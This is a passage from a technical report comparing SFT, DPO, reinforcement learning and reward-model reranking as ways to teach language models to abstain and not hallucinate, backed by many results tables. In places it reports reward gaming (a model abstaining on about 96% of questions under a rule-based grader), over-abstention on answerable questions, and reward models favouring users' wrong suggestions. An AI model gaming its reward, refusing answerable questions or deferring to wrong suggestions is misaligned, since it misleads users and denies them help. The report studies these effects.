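| Before training, with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | −5.7 |
| The same, then DPO for instruction-following | 24.6 | 35.0 | −10.4 |
| The same, then DPO for factual accuracy | 19.8 | 23.9 | −4.1 |
| The same, then DPO for both | 23.7 | 30.3 | −6.6 |
| SFT with its own answers to factual instructions | 19.9 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
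| The same, then DPO for both | 25.9 | 28.5 | −2.6 |

Starting from the same SFT model, DPO added 8.2 false claims per biography when trained on preferences for instruction-following, and removed 2.9 when trained on preferences for accuracy alone. Judges of instruction-following tend to like long, detailed replies, which leave more room for error. On general instructions, however, the model trained for accuracy won only 40.8% of comparisons with the model trained for instruction-following.

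### Removing claims the model can't recall

Some of a model's own answers are false, so they are an imperfect guide to what it knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the human answers and removes whatever the model could not recall. Its method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims. A second model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B-Base, about 79% of the factual claims in the answers to 3,468 instructions were kept.

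The trained models then described 500 people and 500 other entities. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from the reported counts and percentages.

| Qwen3-4B | Abstentions (out of 500) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| Entities, standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,460 |
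| Entities, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,160 |

On biographies, Recall Rewrite scores higher than standard SFT if a false claim counts against the model at least 0.36 times as much as a true one counts for it. On entities, which the model knew more about to begin with, the break-even point is about 1.5, so standard SFT scores higher at λ = 1. Becker and colleagues' headline measure doesn't show this tradeoff because it is a version of FActScore that treats every abstention as a perfect answer. On biographies, that measure rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Among the people each model wrote about, the average rose from about 34 to 52, but Recall Rewrite had abstained on many of the harder people to write about. FLAME's SFT recipe did no better than standard SFT in this setting.

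In a more tightly controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues fixed the training set at 1,777 answers and 302 refusals and varied the share of known factual claims in the answers. The model abstained on 214 of the 500 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were known, and 4 when none were. The refusals therefore had very little effect on abstention unless the answers stayed within the model's knowledge. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts this, because unknown claims in the answers make confident detail part of the default response to unfamiliar subjects. However, the sets also differed in the average number of claims per answer, which was 16.5 in the all-known set and 12.6 in the none-known set.

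The two SFT models abstained at the following rates on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The rates for answerable questions were calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| | Standard SFT: unanswerable | Standard SFT: answerable | Recall Rewrite: unanswerable | Recall Rewrite: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 11.5% | 64.1% | 22.5% |
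| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 11.7% | 66.3% | 26.6% |
| Search questions with invented nouns | 50.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 47.3% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model abstained more on both answerable and unanswerable questions in all three categories. For invented concepts and nouns, abstentions rose more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the model became better at telling the two apart. For false premises, it became slightly worse at this. A developer who looked only at unanswerable questions would see a large improvement in all three categories and miss that the model declined nearly half of the answerable questions in the last row.

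### Why a right-or-wrong reward eliminates abstention

The treatment of abstention matters even more in reinforcement learning, where the reward determines it directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of replies to each question. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

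A two-way reward gives +1 to a correct reply and −1 to anything else. A three-way reward gives +1 to a correct reply, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a wrong reply. Suppose the model samples eight replies and one of them is "I don't know". Its advantage depends on the other seven:

| The other seven replies | Advantage of "I don't know", two-way reward | Advantage of "I don't know", three-way reward |
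|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong | 0 | +2.65 |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| 6 correct, 1 wrong | −1.73 | −0.90 |

Under the two-way reward, the advantage is never positive. If no reply is correct, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If any reply is correct, training pushes the abstention down along with the wrong answers. Abstention therefore declines until the model stops sampling it. Under the three-way reward, abstaining gains whenever wrong replies outnumber correct ones, which is the 50% threshold that goes with λ = 1. (Wei and colleagues describe every group that contains a correct reply as one that discourages abstention, but by their own formula that holds only if correct replies outnumber wrong ones.)

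They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of questions and tested it on four. These are the averages without retrieved documents:

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22.7 | 15.9 | 61.4 | −38.7 |
| SFT on answers only | 21.3 | 0.0 | 78.7 | −57.4 |
| SFT with "I don't know" targets | 9.8 | 78.9 | 11.3 | −1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 28.6 | 0.8 | 70.6 | −42.0 |
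| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 18.6 | 68.5 | 12.9 | 5.7 |

Changing the targets lowered SFT's hallucination rate by 67 points, and changing the reward lowered reinforcement learning's by 58. The two methods' hallucination rates differ by only 1.6 points when the targets and the reward both encourage abstention, but reinforcement learning gives nearly twice as many correct answers. SFT with "I don't know" targets scores higher than reinforcement learning only when λ is above 5.5. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reinforcement learning with the three-way reward gave more correct answers than SFT with those targets (31.0% against 19.9%) and fewer wrong ones (20.5% against 33.5%), so it scores higher at every λ.

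Other experiments support this account of the reward. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when the reward for abstaining was −3 and abstained when it was 0. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used SFT to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to abstain, which it did on 17.9% of questions. Reinforcement learning that scored abstentions the same as wrong answers then reduced this to 0.9%.

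The size of the abstention reward determines how cautious the model becomes, because with a reward of s, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds (1 + s)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of s on one benchmark, CRAG, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
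|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They recommend a reward of 0 as the best balance, but they judge balance at λ = 1, the penalty that this reward matches. At λ = 3, the higher reward performs better.

The grader also matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple rule, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so abstaining would have earned more reward on average than answering.

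### How far better targets can take SFT

Yang and colleagues argue from the BARREL experiments that SFT has a ceiling. They varied the ratio of known to unknown questions in the SFT data. With more known questions, the model gave more correct answers, but the combined share of correct answers and abstentions fell. The sum of accuracy and incorrect refusals stayed nearly constant, so the model had learned no new facts and was only more willing to answer questions it had previously refused incorrectly.

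A constant sum does not by itself prove that there is a ceiling, because an SFT model that perfectly separated known from unknown questions would have the same sum, all of it correct answers. The results of reinforcement learning after SFT are better evidence. Training with a three-way reward took the 8-billion-parameter model from 31.9% correct and 50.2% wrong to 40.7% correct and 29.6% wrong. No change of ratio had improved both rates. SFT was still necessary, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model already produces. A model trained with the same reward but without that SFT stage abstained on only 3% of questions.

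Some of what looks like a limit of SFT is due to the form of the targets. Wei and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems unrelated to the training questions:

| GSM8K | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.0% | 0.7% |
| SFT on answers only | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" targets | 2.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, with abstentions | 79.5% | 0.9% |

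The two SFT models that collapsed were trained on bare answers, which probably taught them to skip the intermediate steps that arithmetic requires. The fourth model was trained on its own reasoning, ending in either a correct answer or "I don't know", and it lost little. After this kind of SFT, Qwen answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly and 48.4% incorrectly, compared with 9.8% and 11.3% after SFT with bare "I don't know" targets. So two SFT runs that both include abstentions can differ by 37 points in hallucination rate.

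### DPO on the same known and unknown questions

Wei and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents. For unknown questions, each pair ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. For all other questions, each pair ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues' pairs lacked. In a variant called iterative DPO, Wei and colleagues repeatedly built new pairs from the latest model and trained it again. The shares of correct answers and abstentions for DPO can be calculated from the reported scores and hallucination rates.

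| Average over four question sets | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 | −16.4 |
| SFT on answers only | 41.1 | 0.0 | 58.9 | −17.8 |
| SFT with "I don't know" targets | 40.1 | 11.1 | 48.8 | −8.7 |
| DPO | 41.0 | 7.9 | 51.1 | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 44.3 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 40.8 | 16.4 | 42.8 | −2.0 |
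| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 44.4 | 36.8 | 18.8 | 25.6 |

DPO and SFT scored within 1.4 points of each other when they used the same division of questions. Three rounds of training on fresh pairs raised DPO's score by 22.7 points, but a fourth round lowered it by 14.6. A developer would need held-out questions to know when to stop training.

The gap between DPO and reinforcement learning is partly due to the different thresholds used in training. In the SFT and DPO data, a question counted as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If the model is right 2% of the time, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 256 samples will be correct, so SFT and DPO train it to answer. The three-way reward trains it to abstain on the same question because the threshold is 50%. A fairer comparison would build DPO pairs that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer whenever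 most samples are wrong.

Becker and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO using public versions of OLMo 3 7B saved after successive stages of training. On the 500 biographies, the DPO stage raised abstentions from 9 to 200 and supported claims from 4,638 to 5,230, while unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200. On the entity set, the DPO stage increased both supported and unsupported claims. Becker and colleagues' own SFT model, trained from the same base with Recall Rewrite, made fewer unsupported claims than the DPO version, about 4,200 against 6,200 on biographies and 1,400 against 2,300 on entities. It also made fewer supported claims. At λ = 1, it scores higher than the DPO version on biographies and almost the same on entities. The official models were trained on different instructions, so the data differ here as well as the method, but the comparison shows that SFT with edited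 targets can match a DPO stage on this score.

### A two-way reward that accepts "I don't know"

A binary reward need not eliminate abstention if it gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a reply a reward of 1 if a checking model detected no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Abstentions also received 1 because they contradict nothing.

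A model could maximise this reward by always abstaining, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents that. The exact solution used to derive DPO multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, abstains 5% and is wrong 35%. If training removes the wrong answers, the trained model will be correct 92% of the time and abstain 8%. On a question the reference model never gets right, the trained model will always abstain. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, however, the model wrote very short and uninformative replies.

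The SFT and DPO baselines both started from eight replies per prompt. VeriScore, a retrieval-based measure, gave the share of each reply's claims that were correct. SFT trained on the highest-scoring reply, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pair of similar length. The Qwen3-8B results below are the share of claims that were false for biographies, and the share of questions answered wrongly for PopQA and GPQA, two sets of short questions.

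| | Biographies | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 75.3 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 65.2 | 49.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 45.8 | 26.8 | 28.3 |

SFT and DPO drew on the same replies and scores, so their comparison is one of the cleaner ones available. DPO was ahead by 8.4 points on biographies and 5.2 on PopQA. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was ahead by 5.5 points on biographies, but neither method reduced wrong answers on PopQA. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore applied the same measure to fresh samples and did much better than DPO. Keeping reinforcement learning but replacing VeriScore with the two-way reward cut wrong answers on PopQA by another 16.8 points. Chen and colleagues did not train SFT or DPO with the two-way reward, because the replies to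 many prompts all earned 0 or all earned 1, which made building the training data inefficient.

Wrong answers fell almost entirely because the model abstained. On PopQA the final model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had lost no knowledge.

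### Reward models have defaults too

Kang and colleagues also tested their hypothesis on reward models, which they trained to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. In every training set, half of the familiar examples were correct and half were false. If the unfamiliar training examples were all correct, the reward model's output on unfamiliar test answers drifted towards 1, whether or not those answers were true. If the unfamiliar training examples were all false, the output drifted towards 0.

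In a reranker, a default of 1 would favour guessing and a default of 0 would favour abstaining, but neither would help it choose between two names.

Kang and colleagues proposed getting the cautious default by training the reward model on answers sampled from the same pretrained model it is built from. When that model has learned nothing about a subject, most of its answers will be wrong, so most unfamiliar examples will get low rewards. The researchers call the result a conservative reward model. A standard reward model was trained on answers from the stronger GPT-3.5, which included many true claims it could not verify, and it overestimated rewards on unfamiliar subjects.

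They compared the two in reinforcement learning, with Llama-2-7B writing biographies and plot summaries. The share of true claims was:

| | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The models trained with the two reward models made about the same number of true claims, so the gain came from fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model made up a yellow dog and its young owner. The model trained with the conservative reward model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

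Best-of-n reranking should be vulnerable to the same overestimates. Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs from the same model that supplied the candidates, which would have made it conservative in this sense. That choice of data may explain some of their reranker's success at abstaining. A reward model trained on a stronger model's answers might have led the reranker to select guesses more often.

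The answering model's training can also leave a reranker with almost no abstentions to choose from. Wei and colleagues took majority votes among increasing numbers of samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before further training, drawing more samples increased correct answers and abstentions and reduced wrong answers. After SFT on answers only, or reinforcement learning with the two-way reward, the vote almost never produced an abstention, however many samples they drew.

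Chen and colleagues scored eight replies to each training prompt against retrieved documents and used the best one as an SFT target, which barely changed the model. Giving that reply to the user would have been best-of-8 reranking with a scorer that used retrieved documents, but they evaluated only the trained models.

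## Tests of whether reward models recognise correct answers and justified abstention

A reranker returns a good answer only if its reward model scores that answer highest. Researchers can test this by having the reward model score answers whose quality they already know. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Random scoring would be right 50% of the time on pairs, and 25% of the time when the model must pick one good answer from a set with three bad ones.

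A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still make frequent mistakes when choosing from a larger batch of answers. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a right answer outscores a wrong one 80% of the time. The right answer then outscores all three of three different wrong answers about 61% of the time, and all six of six about 48%.

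### Picking the accurate reply

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test built from 475 prompts written by real users. The researchers collected replies from several language models, telling some of them to make subtle factual errors. Two other language models then labelled each reply accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers kept only replies on which both agreed. The reward model has to pick the one accurate reply out of four.

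| Scorer | Accuracy on the factuality test (%) |
|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (language model as judge) | 87.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (language model as judge) | 82.7 |
| Allen Institute reward model, 70B | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (language model as judge) | 75.5 |
| Allen Institute reward model, 8B | 74.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9 |

The two Skywork models are the same size and come from the same Llama family, so training probably accounts for most of the 14.7-point gap between them. The Allen Institute's reward model scored 7 points higher with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion.

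*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retests some of the same models and reports higher overall RewardBench 2 scores, for example 89.4% instead of 84.1% for the leading Skywork model. The difference probably comes from how the overall score was calculated, since the model's 2025 results average 89.2% if every prompt counts equally and one of the six subsets is left out.

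The factuality test may be easier than reranking a model's own guesses, because some of the test's errors were inserted deliberately by models that may have known the truth, whereas a reranker faces errors that come from ignorance. Older reward models did much worse on another test of correctness, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs right and wrong replies to hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that three reward models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 58% and 64% on it. *JudgeBench* also found GPT-4o only slightly better than chance as a judge.

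Malik and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts reranking results. They sampled 16 replies per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and had each of 113 reward models select one. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with its average best-of-16 result over seven tests, and the factuality subset was the best single predictor. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, a set of short factual questions and the test closest to this report's subject, perhaps because spotting an error in a long reply does not help much with recognising an obscure name.

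Benchmark scores are a poorer guide to how well reward models work in training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results in reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training.

A user's wrong suggestion can also change which answer a reward model favours. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models they tested favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. A reranker is therefore less reliable on a question such as "It was Geoffrey Hinton who won, wasn't it?" than on the same question asked neutrally.

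### A justified "I don't know" against a false answer

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of replies based on supplied documents. In 250 pairs the documents contain the answer, and the better reply gives it. In another 250 the documents lack the answer, and the better reply abstains. The paper calls these abstentions "refusals", though they are unrelated to safety. Two further groups of pairs compare a reply that the documents support with one that they don't.

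Most of the scorers are language-model judges that read both replies and pick the better one. Because the order of the replies can affect the choice, a judge got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Correct in both orders (%) | Should answer | Should abstain | Supported answer | Supported summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 59.2 |
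| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 48.4 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | 48.0 | 47.6 |

The specialist judges SFRJudge and Skywork both did worse than the general-purpose Llama model when abstaining was right. Skywork-70B scored below chance in these cases because it favours replies with content. A judge that always chose the first reply would also score below chance, but it would score zero in the first column, where Skywork-70B scored 82.4%. Xu, Bansal and colleagues suggest that the bias towards replies with content may be a side effect of fine-tuning on judging tasks. Telling the judges which criterion to apply reduced it somewhat.

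In the legal reward-model study, Franzone and colleagues ran newer and smaller scorers on a held-out part of the same benchmark. Each scorer scored every reply separately, so the order of the replies didn't matter and chance was 50%. For ordinary language models such as Ministral-8B, the score was the log-probability of the reply. The last column below is 100% minus the one before it, since a scorer that ranks the abstention first in 30% of pairs discards it in the other 70%.

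| | Should answer: accuracy (%) | Should abstain: accuracy (%) | Justified abstention discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70.0 | 2.0 | 98 |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 88.6 | 32.0 | 68 |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 56.8 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8 | 20.0 | 80 |
| Ministral-8B | 74.4 | 30.0 | 70 |
| Ministral-8B after DPO | 93.0 | 78.0 | 22 |

If a batch held one justified "I don't know" and one false answer, a reranker using untrained Ministral-8B would return the false answer seven times in ten. Each group had only about 50 pairs, so the margin of error on that figure is about 13 points. Length can't explain the result, because abstentions average 64 tokens in the full benchmark and false answers average 63.

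The two accuracies would add up to 100% for a scorer that favoured content over abstention equally often whether or not the documents held the answer. Untrained Ministral-8B's add up to 104%, so it could barely tell the two situations apart. After DPO they add up to 171%. A general shift towards abstention can't explain that gain, because it would have lowered the accuracy in the first column.

### SFT and DPO as ways to train a judge

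Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on 2,540 preference pairs, 1,600 from ContextualJudgeBench and 940 about Australian criminal law. They used both replies in each pair for DPO and only the preferred reply for SFT.

| Pairwise accuracy of Ministral-8B (%) | ContextualJudgeBench, 373 pairs | Legal set, 156 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| SFT | 60.3 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 91.7 |

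SFT's gains are within the margins of error of about 7 and 11 points, while DPO's are well outside them. Two more DPO runs with different random seeds scored 71.6% and 71.9% on ContextualJudgeBench.

The test suits DPO unusually well, as Franzone and colleagues acknowledge. On ContextualJudgeBench, the judge is right when log π(w) − log π(l) is positive, where w is the preferred reply and l the rejected one. This difference equals the same difference under the reference model plus the margin m in the DPO loss, so any increase in m raises it by the same amount. SFT directly optimises only log π(w).

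SFT had other handicaps. According to the paper's formula, the SFT loss averages over every token in the prompt and reply. The prompt contains the supplied documents, so a short reply makes up only a small part of what the model learned to predict. The researchers also tuned the learning rate and number of training passes on DPO, then reused them for SFT.

The 91.7% on the legal set needs more caution than the 72.7%. In the original legal pairs, justified abstentions averaged 12 tokens and the false answers paired with them averaged 104, so a judge could succeed by looking at length. The researchers had an untrained Ministral-8B rewrite the short replies. Where the documents lacked the answer, it wrote longer abstentions. Where they contained the answer, it replaced the unjustified abstention with a confident reply that ignored the documents. The pairs in this second group no longer contain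 an abstention, so they can't penalise a judge that favours abstaining too often. The two groups make up 138 of the 156 test pairs. The same rewriting prompts also produced training pairs, so the judge may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style.

A test on United States housing law avoids both problems. Untrained Ministral-8B preferred "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was yes and 0.3% of the others. After DPO, it was right on 60.7% of the first group and 74.2% of the second. The prompt included the relevant statute, so the test measures reading more than recall. Accuracy on 117 bar exam questions rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, but this gain could be chance.

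The study tested only how the DPO model ranked finished replies, so it does not establish that the model would answer legal questions better. DPO may also have caused likelihood displacement, which a ranking test would not detect.

### Confident and long answers

A hedged answer, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was Sugeno", falls between a plain answer and "I don't know". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. For two answers to the same question, a gap that large would imply that a judge prefers the plain one more than 99% of the time. Phrases that stressed certainty scored 0.82, so the reward model penalised hedging more than it rewarded bold claims. The human raters in the study had a similar bias, which suggests that reward models learn it from their training data.

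*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a related test in which researchers attached different confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models favoured high stated confidence whether the reply was originally the better or worse of its pair.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the hedged correct answer scored higher, on a broad academic exam (MMLU) and on a question set with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA). The "corrected" columns show results after a repair described below.

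| Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one (%) | MMLU | MMLU, corrected | PlausibleQA | PlausibleQA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46.3 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 55.6 | 79.9 | 62.8 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.9 | 78.2 | 24.4 | 46.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.8 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 46.0 | 50.5 | 40.1 | 46.1 |

On MMLU, the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. Hedging lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. When both answers were wrong, the models usually still scored the hedged one lower, although on PlausibleQA the AllenAI model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

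To correct the bias against hedging, the researchers averaged the reward model's internal vectors for hedged answers and for plain ones, then removed the direction of the difference from the vector used for scoring. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also scored hedged answers higher mostly where hedging was appropriate. On PlausibleQA, corrected Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 74.3% of the time for questions it ranked correctly, but only 23.1% of the time for those it ranked wrongly. The reward model therefore contained some information about its own reliability that the bias against hedging had hidden.

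This is only indirectly relevant to abstention, because a hedged answer still names someone. SimpleQA's graders would mark "I'm not sure, but I think it was Sugeno" as correct, so a reranker that prefers an unhedged wrong name replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Some reward models now score long answers too high, and others score them too low. Fein and colleagues compared wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems with correct ones of about the same length, then with correct ones padded to 477 words on average. Padding raised DeBERTa's accuracy at identifying the correct solution from 49.5% to 83.7%, but lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 81.2% to 56.2% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 84.9% to 71.0%. The researchers attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for long answers.

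The hard level of *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models prefer a correct reply to a wrong one written in a more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores on that level of 42.1% and 49.3% for two earlier Skywork models, below the 50% expected by chance, and 93.5% for the best recent one. The pairs cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, so the scores don't measure factual accuracy alone.

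Rewards designed for factuality have similar faults. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) scored the outputs of several training methods with each method's own reward and found that the rewards were inconsistent with one another and with the benchmarks. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's replies above those of the FLAME-trained model.

### More samples, and voting instead of scoring

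Gao and colleagues found that quality rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows, but they used a large reward model as the measure of true quality. The reranking experiments above can't locate a similar peak for checked facts because each used only one number of candidates, 16 for Malik and colleagues and 64 for Fein and colleagues. In Fein and colleagues' experiment, on school arithmetic, average accuracy was 62.1%, and correcting the reward models' length bias raised it only to 62.8%.

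The abstention results do allow a calculation. Take a question that a model can't answer. Each sample is "I don't know" with a probability of 20% and otherwise a new false answer. All abstentions use the same words and so get the same score, which means that extra copies don't help, while every new false answer is another chance to beat them. With normally distributed scores and the 78% accuracy of Ministral-8B after DPO, the system abstains this often:

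| n | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 20% | 29% | 38% | 36% | 11% |

The rate peaks at n = 6. By n = 100, reranking gives more false answers than a single sample. With untrained Ministral-8B, whose accuracy on these pairs was 30%, reranking does harm even at n = 2, where the abstention rate has fallen to 14%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed distribution, but reranking two samples is worse than taking one whenever the scorer ranks a false answer above the abstention more than half the time.

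One possible defence is a reward model that also outputs an estimate of its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues trained one to produce a range of scores for each reply, so that a system can choose cautiously, using a score near the bottom of the range. They found that this improved the reward model's decisions. But the ranges are meant to capture disagreement among human judges, and people may agree on a false answer.

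Majority voting needs no reward model because it returns the most common answer. In the award example, three of the ten replies named Sugeno, six gave wrong names and one abstained. If the six wrong names all differ, voting returns Sugeno, while a reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy would score his name above all six about 48% of the time. If four of the six wrong replies give the same name, voting returns that name. The reward model then has only three different wrong names to score below Sugeno's, which it does about 61% of the time. Voting therefore works better when errors are scattered, and a reward model can help when the answering model repeats one mistake.

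Voting has no scorer to exploit, but a larger n can still lower accuracy. If a single sample is right 30% of the time but one wrong answer is more common, a vote over enough samples will never choose the right answer.

A system can also use votes to abstain, by answering only when enough samples agree. Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check on SimpleQA was a small version of this. Voting among judges has been less useful. Xu, Bansal and colleagues combined verdicts from three judges and, separately, ten verdicts from one judge. Neither approach reliably beat the best single verdict. The three judges agreed only slightly more often than chance, so outvoting one judge's mistake usually meant relying on two others that were no more dependable.

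## An independent reproduction of factuality training methods

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tested their own method on a model and with a grader they chose. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published by Amatya, Setty and colleagues in October 2026, is an independent attempt to reproduce five published training methods. The researchers first copied each method's original setup, then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models with the same grader and automatic fact-checker. On short factual questions, none of the five gave significantly more correct answers than the original model.

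The study covers SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but not reranking by a reward model. The five methods are:

- FLAME, in which Lin and colleagues combined SFT, partly on the model's own answers, with DPO on preferences that include factual accuracy
- *FactAlign* (2024), which uses KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad, and adds marks for individual sentences
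- *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for true statements in the model's reasoning
- FactGRPO, the reproduction's name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning that rewards a high share of supported claims in long answers
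- *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning in which the prompt tells the model how well it seems to know the answer

FactAlign starts from a model that already follows instructions. The other four methods begin with an SFT stage of their own.

### Fewer attempts and a better percentage

Amatya and colleagues tested the models on the first 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and graded the answers with GPT-4o. These are the results for the untrained model, FLAME and the two methods that changed the model most. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the other figures.

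| SimpleQA (%) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 18.1 | −12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 11.7 | 21.5 | −8.5 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 8.9 | −48.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 4.9 | −90.2 |

| TruthfulQA (%) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions | Score at λ = 1 |
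|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6 | 10.8 | 47.6 | 46.6 | −6.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 10.8 | 46.8 | 47.5 | −4.4 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 36.8 | 40.1 | 36.6 | −17.0 |
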